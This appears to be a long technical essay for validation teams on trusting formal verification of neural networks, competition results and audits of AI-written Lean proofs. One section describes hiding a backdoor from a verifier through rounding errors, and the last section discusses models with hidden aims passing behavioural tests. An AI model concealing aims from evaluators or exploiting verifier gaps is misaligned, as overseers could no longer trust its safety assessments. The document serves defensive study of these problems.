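(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float64 [2])
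  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.0))
```

The last line describes a violation of the claim. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies all the assertions, and the claim holds if none exists. A mistake in the input region can therefore make the claim vacuously true. For example, if someone swaps the lower and upper limits of the first input, no input can satisfy the assertions, whatever the network does.

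Until 2026 the community relied on VNN-LIB 1.0. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists its faults. Version 1.0 had no formal definition of its syntax, so verifier developers implemented incompatible variants. It couldn't express whether a claim was about exact numbers or rounded ones. It also allowed only one network per claim, so people merged several networks into a single file before verification, and the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

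Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB fixes these problems, and its designers formalised the language in the proof assistant Agda. ONNX still has no formal definition of what a network file computes, so two tools can interpret the network differently even when they interpret the claim the same way. A working group has been writing a definition for a subset of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the versions of both ONNX and VNN-LIB, which people sometimes forget to do.

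### Proofs from Marabou

Most verifiers give only a verdict. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou can also produce a proof tree, much like the table above, when it concludes that a claim holds. Each fork in the tree is a split on one ReLU, and each leaf contains the multipliers that rule out a violation in that case. In the original experiments, the proof checker revealed 77 leaves where the recorded multipliers didn't produce a contradiction, probably because of rounding.

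The early design still required users to take several things on trust. Marabou simplifies the problem before it starts recording, and the 2022 proofs don't cover that step. Its built-in checker can make its own rounding errors because it uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. In the version that *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes, proof production worked with only some of Marabou's features.

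Researchers therefore wrote a separate checker in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a prototype that let the user trade reliability for speed, for instance by accepting parts of a proof without checking them. A validation team should find out which options the developer used, since the checker may have accepted a proof without checking all of it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a later version, Imarabou, which comes with formal guarantees about the checker. Imarabou starts from a table of equations and limits that Marabou extracted from the network, so the team must also confirm that the table matches the ONNX file.

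The main drawback of these proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Marabou also records many intermediate results that it may need later. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing the unnecessary ones made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. This makes proofs more practical for networks that Marabou can already handle, but proof size can still grow exponentially.

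### Rounding errors and hidden backdoors

Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a particular machine adds the numbers.

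In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used this effect to hide a backdoor, a deliberate fault that an attacker can trigger. The verifier missed the backdoor, so it certified the network as robust. A very small random change to the network's weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that other attacks were possible.

In the same year, Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that a verifier can accept false claims about a network nobody has tampered with. They took an ordinarily trained network and searched for inputs that violated claims a verifier had accepted. They found some because the verifier had ignored rounding.

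Some tools now account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, say that its results remain sound under rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the network may run on a graphics processor that adds the numbers in a different order, so a validation team still has to compare the verifier's assumptions with the deployed hardware. Proving a stricter bound than the claim requires also helps. If y must be positive, a proof that y ≥ 0.01 leaves room for small rounding errors.

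### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which are difficult to find because nobody knows the right answer to a hard question in advance. If one tool reports that a claim holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, the claim may be true, or there may be a counterexample that none of the tools found.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on 26 neural networks containing a total of 206 hidden counterexamples. Each network was trained to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and correct answers almost everywhere near them. Standard attacks, which follow the network's gradients toward a wrong answer, don't find these inputs, so a verifier has to rely on its verification procedure instead. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

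*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark in which every claim had a counterexample, so a verifier that never accepted a claim would have passed. The 2026 version seems to mix true and false claims, since five verifiers each accepted the same number, 14 of the 60. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, PyRAT found seven, and CORA, a verifier from Munich, found none. CORA answered "unknown" or ran out of time on the rest, which is unhelpful but safe. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. α,β-CROWN received one, but its score was not a blind test because its own team had proposed the benchmark.

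A validation team can use planted counterexamples too. Before relying on a verifier, the team can train a few networks of the same design as the developer's, hide a fault in each, and see whether the verifier accepts any of them.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between neural network verifiers. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The organisers set them 3,618 claims about networks ranging in size from about a hundred parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track.

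The organisers run every tool themselves on rented servers. Each team supplies scripts that install its tool and apply it to any network and claim in the standard formats. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, so a validation team can run several verifiers on its own machines in much the same way.

When two tools disagree about a claim, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. They run the network on that input, using a fixed version of standard software for ONNX networks, and check whether the output violates the claim. If it does, the tools that reported that the claim holds are wrong. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing.

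In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region. This was a mistake, because two tools could give opposite answers and both receive points. For the network above, the claim is true for all inputs between 0 and 1, the only inputs it covers. But x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.0001 give y = 0.4999 − 0.5001 = −0.0002, which looks like a violation.

Since 2026, the input must be exactly inside the region. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against tools that accepted the claim. In the example, a tool could submit x₁ = x₂ = 0, where y is 0, and receive full points for "refuting" a true claim. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. A team validating a safety claim shouldn't copy this rule and should instead treat such a near miss as a reason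 to ask for a larger margin.

### What a verdict in the competition means

The rules make a false "holds" much harder to expose than a false "violated". The tool ACT accepted all 200 claims about small vision transformers, which are similar in design to language models. α,β-CROWN accepted 123 and the other tools fewer. ACT may well be right, because the people who proposed these claims had removed most of the ones with counterexamples. But for the same reason, a faulty tool that accepted everything would have scored just as well. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason for some caution.

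Some tools report that a claim "holds" without proving it for certain. SobolBox samples a network at many points, searches for its extreme outputs, and reports that the claim holds if it finds no violation. Its author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got full marks in the competition on 60 claims about a network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway. For larger networks, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has a statistical method that provides only a probabilistic guarantee. A validation team should therefore check how a tool reached its verdict, even if it did well in the competition.

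Vibecheck, which came second, raises a different question of trust, because two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. It received no penalties, whereas three established tools, NeuralSAT, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, received 94, 58 and one respectively. The penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so these counts don't prove that Vibecheck has fewer soundness bugs. Avoiding penalties on 3,618 claims is good evidence that Vibecheck is reliable on networks that weren't designed to fool it, but weaker evidence that it's reliable on networks that were.

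Checkable proofs would make most of these doubts irrelevant. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs of "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal, but the competition did not require them in 2026, and Marabou did not take part.

### Certificates for controllers

A verifier checks a property of one run of a network, from input to output. A network that controls a drone runs many times a second, and each output affects the next input, so a safety claim about the drone has to cover the whole flight.

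The gateway had the same problem, and induction solved it. A barrier function does this for a controller. It assigns a number B to each state of the system and must meet three conditions:

1. B is at most 0 in every starting state.
2. B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most 0 now, it will be at most 0 after the controller's next step.

By induction, B never rises above 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the gateway, B = t − 100 works because it starts at −100 and the approval rule keeps it from going above 0.

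For a drone, the state includes position, speed and angle, and people can rarely guess a suitable function. Researchers train a second neural network to be B, then use a verifier to check the conditions over the whole range of states. The training doesn't need to be trustworthy, because it produces a certificate that can be checked, but that check is necessary. The 2026 competition included 12 claims about learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and six were false.

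The certificate applies to the real system only to the extent that the equations describe its motion accurately. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Its designers kept the problem manageable by replacing the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. Verifiers proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 claims, but the proofs are about a drone that moves as the approximation predicts. An engineer would still have to bound how far a real drone's motion can differ from that prediction, including the effects of wind.

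If the system is subject to chance, the certificate can be a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose V is such a quantity, is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and starts at 0.01. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%. If the system is stopped as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of V is at least the probability that it has reached an unsafe state, because V is at least 1 there. That expected value started at 0.01 and can't have risen, so the probability can't exceed 0.01. A validation team must check the conditions on V for every state and decide whether the assumed probabilities are realistic.

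### Proofs about average performance

Some claims are about how often a network is right rather than its worst output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers.

The most obvious way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every input and count the correct answers. If each input consists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. For example, if one part of the network gives more weight to larger numbers, the proof can establish this once and apply it to many inputs.

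Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but the loss was smaller for strategies based on a more accurate understanding of the network. The main obstacle was the many small, irregular errors in the weights. Each error is harmless, but a short proof has to use a worst-case bound for each one, and these can add up to make the overall bound useless.

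The counting method is infeasible for a language model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, recognises 50,257 tokens, or pieces of text, so it has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token inputs. Researchers working on compact proofs hope that interpretability research will find enough structure in large models to shorten the proofs. The 2024 results support this idea for toy models, but they also show how quickly unexplained details add up.

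### How far this is from frontier language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Each claim concerns small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to all 150,528 input values.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It tries to show that the model's choice of the next token stays the same when its internal representation of a text changes slightly. For one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. However, it relies on estimated bounds, which it widens by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, sampling and attacks found no errors in 450 cases. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54%, but with some errors. Because the factor was chosen through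 testing, the results are not proofs like the hand-worked example.

Leading AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their models. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025 with published weights, has about a trillion parameters and is a rough guide to their size.

| Network | Parameters | How many times larger Kimi K2 is |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the competition | up to 76,000 | 13 million |
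| GPT-2 | 124 million | 8,000 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 7,000 |

The first row is probably the most informative, because vision transformers are the closest in design to language models and current verifiers struggle with them. α,β-CROWN settled 62% of the claims about them within 100 seconds each, even though the proposers had removed the claims a simple method could prove.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One network trained for easier verification classified 84% correctly, and a verifier could confirm that 66% would still be classified correctly after brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. For the corresponding network tested against changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

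For now, a developer can more realistically verify a small network that works beside a large one. The safeNLP benchmark contains two networks of about 4,000 parameters that could serve as filters for a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their points. The claim is that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

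Of the 1,080 claims in the competition, verifiers proved 418 and found counterexamples to 662. A counterexample here is a list of numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers only the numbers inside the box, and a user's question may fall outside it if it is phrased in a way the designers never generated. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Confirming all 418 proofs with a second verifier would therefore not show whether the filter recognises the questions that real patients ask.

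## The work of auditing very large proofs written by AI

Verification of large neural networks usually stops because the computer runs out of time. A computer can nearly always finish checking a large proof in Lean or Rocq, but there are too few people who can say what the proof is about. AI systems now write tens of millions of lines of proof in a few weeks. A validation team that receives such a proof has to find the small part worth reading.

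### Compiling Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude agents wrote Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August 2026. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Kevin Buzzard was well placed to assess the proof because he leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem.

His own computer had too little memory to compile the code, so he used a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the code also passed comparator. He counted 13.4 million lines, which took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Lean was slow to move between files even on that machine, and he found it easier to explore the proof through web pages Anthropic supplied.

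A reviewer who borrows the developer's machine loses some independence, because whoever controls a computer could alter what it displays. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, and the code is public, so anyone whose computer has enough memory can repeat the test. A team validating a safety claim should still rent its own machine.

Buzzard also looked for cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* recounts that he asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned about 100 lines, which he read himself. They defined a convenience tactic, a shorthand for building proofs, and he concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. This method reduced his reading by a factor of more than 100,000, but it relied on the agent to flag everything suspicious. An external checker such as nanoda, which also accepted the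 proof, does not depend on such a search.

### Computing time and reading time

Buzzard needed a very large computer, but he had to read almost nothing to know what the proof established. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Mathlib already contained a statement of the theorem, and Anthropic used comparator to confirm that the proved statement matched it.

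The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. In October 2026 Axiom released a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines, which AI agents directed by its staff had written in 24 days. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). By the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The formal statement therefore has to define all the families and exceptions.

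One theorem in Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI systems write, is in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files. The Xena Project estimates that the definitions that determine what the theorem means take up about 5,600 lines. To find them, a reader lists the definitions the theorem uses, then the definitions those use, and so on until reaching a library that people have already checked. The reader can skip the lemmas, since Lean's kernel checks their proofs and they don't affect what the theorem means.

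At an assumed 100 lines an hour, 5,600 lines would take 56 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. The full 250,000 lines would take 2,500 hours, and the whole proof would take more than 200 years.

A theorem's statement can be long even without its proof. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines because Mathlib lacks several of the necessary definitions. Proofs about real software, such as Google DeepMind's proofs about the Signal library, can require even more reading because someone has to describe the processor and the protocol.

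| Project | Lines of proof | Lines that give the statement its meaning | Reading time at 100 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | 1, plus Mathlib's definition of whole-number arithmetic | Minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 | 56 hours |
| Hodge conjecture | None, only a statement | More than 10,000 | More than 100 hours |
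| Security of the Signal library | 6.5 million | About 26,000 | 260 hours |

The length of a proof is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to audit. The Fermat proof is twice as long as the Signal proofs, but auditing it requires almost no reading.

A rate of 100 lines an hour is probably too fast for unfamiliar definitions. One of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, has a formal statement of 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could read it in an afternoon but would need days to certify that it matches the conjecture. If that means three eight-hour days, the rate is about nine lines an hour. At that rate, the definitions for the classification would take about 600 hours.

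Reading the proof itself is usually a poor use of a team's time, because computers are better at checking steps. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's project found a problem in a published argument for one of its main parts, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to take another route. In a smaller example, three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

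### A human audit of ten AI-written proofs

People have nevertheless tried to audit AI-written mathematics by reading it. OpenAI published its ten results of August 2026 as a book, with one chapter for each result, along with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews what human readers had found by 27 August. It draws on 18 assessments of individual chapters, with one to three per chapter.

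They sorted possible findings into four outcomes, which a validation team could use as well.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A reviewer has established that a statement is false or a step invalid | None remaining in a main result |
| Unresolved gap | A necessary step lacks the justification an outsider needs to verify it | Possibly some steps in Chapter 8 |
| Expository omission | A reader can supply the missing steps without changing the claim | Chapter 10 calls a calculation "direct" but doesn't show it |
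| Verification incomplete | The reviewer didn't check deeply enough to decide either way | The overall status of Chapter 8 |

The last category is valuable because a team that could only approve or reject a claim would have to misreport some of its findings. Chapter 8 concerns Ehrhart's conjecture, which is about the maximum volume of certain geometric shapes. One of its two reviewers asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed for a full independent check. Neither had found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki kept both opinions instead of averaging them into one score.

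This reservation applies to the written proof. Lean accepted a formal version of the main result with no unproved steps, so if the formal statement faithfully expresses that result, the theorem doesn't depend on the compressed passages. Those passages are a greater concern for someone who wants to reuse the written argument.

Chapter 6 shows that auditors make mistakes too. It is about quantum games that players repeat in parallel, and one of its conditions involves the probability that the players fail in a round. The typeset text marks failure with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. In an early audit, Sienicki and Sienicki themselves objected to the altered formula. Their objection was reasonable for that formula, but they withdrew it after seeing the proof's actual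 formula on the typeset page.

The same could happen with the payment gateway if software turned t ≤ 100 into t < 100. A reviewer could then correctly object that the gateway allows a total of exactly £100. A team should check every objection against the original file before sending it to the developer, especially if an AI reviewer worked from extracted text.

Later research supported some results without anyone rereading their proofs. Chapter 7 shows that the closest vector problem, a problem about grids of points, is hard to approximate to within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. Zhao Song's later theorem covers factors up to nearly n^(1/8). An algorithm that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the definitions and assumptions match.

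The audit's favourable verdict has limits. The assessments vary in depth, and the 18 documents don't represent 18 independent reviewers. Three chapters had only one assessment each. A reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated the central constant but didn't rederive every estimate that leads to it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also say they are not independent of the record they reviewed, since they organised the project and contributed to it. One works at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology, and the other lists an affiliation with Naturally Intelligent Systems, which also published the project's reviewer form. They used AI to help organise, write and check the article. Their audit is a useful record of what people examined, but a separate team would still have to reach its own verdict.

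### Does cheap checking create a shortage of judges?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that when checking proofs takes almost no effort, the work moves to people who can judge what the proofs mean. For OpenAI's ten results, they measured 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements are short, but few people understand both the subject and Lean well enough to judge them.

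Let g be the cost of producing a checked proof, a the number of expert hours needed to audit its statement, and H the number of hours that experts in a field can spare each year. A laboratory with an annual budget of B can produce B/g proofs a year, while the field can audit the statements of H/a.

If ten experts can each spare 50 hours a year and an audit takes 25 hours, they can audit 20 statements a year. OpenAI reported a computing cost of less than $2,000 per problem for its ten results, so a budget of $1 million could pay for about 500 proofs if every attempt succeeded. If the cost halved, the same budget could pay for about 1,000 proofs, but the experts could still audit only 20 statements a year.

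A referee who works through a proof line by line will probably also notice if the theorem is trivial or oddly worded. When Lean checks the steps, nobody has to read them, so these problems go unnoticed unless someone is assigned to read the theorem statement.

Kallel and El Louadi compare two cases from 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had verified on the same day. In August, OpenAI released the Connes result with a Lean proof, and four weeks later people were still arguing over whether it met the conjecture's conditions. Some participants asked language models which side was right.

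Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that two cases from one company can't establish a general law. Other evidence suggests that attention depends heavily on fame. The Riemann proof attracted dozens of volunteers within a day. All ten August results had at least one human assessment by the end of the month, though the Connes chapter had only one. Another mathematician, Zhou, soon produced a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is further evidence that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that an infinite family of counterexamples exists.

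The evidence of a reviewer shortage is better at Mathlib, where people review every contribution. The Next Web reports about 3,000 open submissions, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of it is poor, and the library doesn't currently accept reviews by AI.

The argument applies less strictly to safety claims, because paying auditors can increase H. Kallel and El Louadi assume a fixed supply of mathematicians who audit other people's work unpaid. A firm that relies on a payment gateway can hire a Lean expert for a week and have its accountant explain the fees. But money won't quickly produce more people who understand both cryptographic protocols and formal proof. Developers who want approval can help by keeping their statements short.

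Kallel and El Louadi also propose publishing how far each audit went, on four levels:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The developer has also put the statements in separate files so that others can audit them.
3. A named expert has audited the statements.
4. Somebody has also published an argument that the formal statement matches the original claim.

They place OpenAI's August results at level two and the May result at level four. A validation report could use the same scale, so that customers don't mistake an accepted proof for an audited claim.

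Some mathematicians want more than a faithful statement. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked but calls this an appeal to authority. He wouldn't say he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a sensible standard for mathematicians who want to understand a subject. A validation team can settle for less, because it needs good reasons to believe a payment limit holds but doesn't need new insight into why.

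### AI reviewers and their error rates

AI reviewers could provide more of the judgement that audits need. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and Anthropic says this caught several false statements early. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a false claim about fractions, and the second agent dropped the plan.

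Tau Ceti uses AI reviewers for all its mathematical code. People instruct them to look for mistranslated definitions, vacuous statements and difficulties that an author has moved elsewhere without resolving. The project regards AI-written definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy" and is working on tools for auditing long chains of them. It also has prototypes that use human and AI judges to compare the quality of reviews.

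Neither project reports what share of mistakes its reviewers miss. The closest measurement is for Monty, which got about one in twelve assertions wrong in its better test with a small model. Monty was translating single sentences, while a mathematical statement may depend on dozens of definitions and is wrong if any important one is wrong.

A low error rate for each definition can therefore leave a long statement in doubt. Suppose that after an AI review each definition has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent. The Connes statement has 22 definitions of its own, so the chance that all are right is 0.99²², or about 80%. For the closest vector problem, with 40 definitions, it is 67%. Mistakes may well cluster in practice, which would change these figures. A team should still ask for the error rate of a whole statement as well as of a single definition.

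A team can test its AI reviewer by planting mistakes. It takes definitions that people have checked carefully, changes a condition or a number in some of them, and counts how many changes the AI finds. If the AI finds all of 50 planted mistakes, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the AI would have to find about 300 planted mistakes without missing any. Even then, planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones.

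An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approval. A person can often confirm a reported mistake in minutes, for instance by trying an input that breaks the definition. An approval gives the person nothing to check, and it is even weaker evidence if the reviewer shares the developer's blind spots, as models often do. It makes sense to have several different models search for faults and to have people read the final definitions anyway.

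### Better libraries and ARIA's planned tools

Auditors have less to read when a proof uses shared definitions that experts have already checked. Mathlib provides such definitions for much of mathematics, but not yet for most sporadic groups.

Auditors can also compare definitions with a second set. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each contains. The smallest, M₁₁, has 7,920. A typing error in a definition would probably change the group's size, and the proof of the size would fail. Somebody could then prove that Axiom's versions of these 15 groups are the same as Höhn's. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, would still lack this check.

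Tau Ceti aims to build trust in each definition in a similar way, by proving further theorems from it and connecting it to other subjects. This works well for mathematical objects with many known properties, but less well for the gateway, since few people will ever prove anything else about one firm's payment rules. A shared library could supply a model of a common processor, but someone would still have to describe the firm's own system.

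ARIA wants to make specifications easier to audit. In the agency's new plan, Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and their assumptions as AI takes over proof. The programme aims to build tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that record where particular choices came from. For the gateway, such a tool might prompt people to check what happens to a refund, or whether £200 in two minutes around midnight is acceptable.

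These were aims in May 2026. If the tools work, they will reduce a, the number of hours per audit. Kallel and El Louadi are probably right that a can't reach zero, because somebody has to answer the questions the tool generates. But cutting an audit from 25 hours to five would let the same ten experts audit 100 statements a year instead of 20.

### Re-checking after something changes

An approval applies to one version of a proof about one version of a system. When something changes, the team has to decide how much work to repeat.

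| What changes | What a computer can repeat | What people should look at again |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker has a bug | Replaying the stored proof with repaired checkers | Any disagreement between checkers |
| A library has a new version | Rebuilding the proof and comparing old and new definitions | Definitions that changed, and those that use them |
| The developer changes the program | Checking the new program's hash and its proof | Whether the model still matches the program |
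| The owner wants a different limit | Running comparator with a new reference file | The new statement |
| The firm adds a second server | Nothing, if the proof files are unchanged | The assumptions about the system's surroundings |

Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean's text handling to get a nonsensical proof accepted, but that proof depended on an additional axiom, which Lean lists. A team that has stored the axiom list of every approved proof can therefore find the ones that might have used this trick without rebuilding anything. Anthropic's Fermat proof lists only the three standard axioms, so it isn't among them. A proof that exploits a kernel bug may not list an extra axiom, and then the team has to replay every stored proof.

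Library updates are riskier because a proof can still compile after a definition has changed. Suppose the gateway's specification took its definition of "day" from a shared library, and a new version switched from London time to Coordinated Universal Time. In summer the formal limit would reset at 1 am in London instead of midnight. Comparator wouldn't detect the change if the team and the developer both used the new library, because their definitions would still match. So the team has to compare the new definitions with the ones it approved.

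Every hour, a Tau Ceti program looks for a recent version of Mathlib that built successfully, and AI workers repair whatever the update breaks. The update goes in only after a full build, an audit of the axioms and a review. The project advises users to depend on a tagged version, since it doesn't audit the security of other versions. A validation team should instead keep the old library until it has a reason to update, because a valid proof stays valid when Mathlib changes.

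Very large proofs can take a lot of computation to update. If the developer changes a basic definition in a project like the Fermat proof, Lean may have to recompile most of the 13 million lines. Anthropic reduced the amount of recompiling by putting statements and proofs in separate files. A theorem that relies on another needs only the other theorem's statement, so an agent can rewrite one proof without forcing Lean to recompile everything built on it. ARIA's planned infrastructure would apply the same idea to a database of models and proofs, so that adding a fact doesn't require checking everything again.

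No software will prompt a review when the firm adds a second server or an employee saves a credit card on a supplier's website, because the proof, the program and their hashes stay the same. The validation team therefore has to put an expiry date on its approval and ask the firm what has changed before renewing it.

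## Safety claims that a proof checker cannot settle

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on its own models. It rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It chose the higher rating because it was less certain, not because it had new evidence.

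Lean's result for `within_limit` can't change this way, even if the developer becomes more worried. But most safety claims about frontier models, the most capable ones, are judgements like Anthropic's, with no proof for a validation team to check.

### Why nobody has written the theorem

A developer might try to formalise "low" by claiming that the probability of the model causing a catastrophe within a year is at most one in a thousand. To state this claim in Lean, the developer would have to define "catastrophe", give a rule for deciding whether the model caused it, and assign probabilities to everything users might ask and every tool they might connect. Researchers have no accepted version of any of these, and companies have no shared number for "low".

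A developer could prove a safety theorem by assuming the claim that is hardest to establish. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a thousand. Lean would accept a proof of this in seconds. But the theorem takes the one-in-a-million figure as a premise, and people disagree about that figure.

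Parts of a broad claim can still be stated formally. If the developer argues that a misaligned agent could do little harm because it can't spend much money, a proof about a payment gateway supports the claim about spending. A claim about what the agent wants is much harder to formalise, because nobody knows how to define a hidden aim in terms of a network's weights.

### Can tests show that a model has no hidden aims?

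Developers mostly support such claims with behavioural evidence, meaning records of what the model did in tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this evidence can't establish that a model has no hidden aims. A model with a hidden aim that behaves well in tests leaves the same record as a model without one.

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators normally get. They found that rules about catastrophic risk often depend on evidence that no outsider could check with that access, and they call this mismatch the audit gap. Their survey is only a rough guide, because they checked four of the 21 texts directly and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

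They accept that tests work well for other claims. If a model writes a working exploit during a test, that one example is enough to show it has the capability. But a claim that a model has no hidden aim covers every situation the model could encounter.

The argument is correct for a model that hides its aim perfectly, but a less careful model might give itself away. Suppose a validation team starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim. Let q be the probability that a model with such an aim would pass all the tests, and suppose that a model without one always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hidden aim after a pass is

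0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

| Probability that a model with a hidden aim passes (q) | Suspicion after the model passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% |

The value of the tests depends almost entirely on q, the probability that a model with hidden aims passes them. A team can estimate q by training several models to have known hidden aims and counting how many pass, much as SoundnessBench plants counterexamples to test neural network verifiers. The estimate will be too low if the real model hides its aims better than these models do. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden aims before release without looking inside the models.

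Until then, they want evaluators to look inside. For a narrow claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, the developer would supply three kinds of evidence:

- a linear probe, which is a simple formula that predicts from the network's internal values whether a prompt calls for a refusal
- activation patching, in which researchers change internal values to find out which parts of the network produce the refusal
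- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training.

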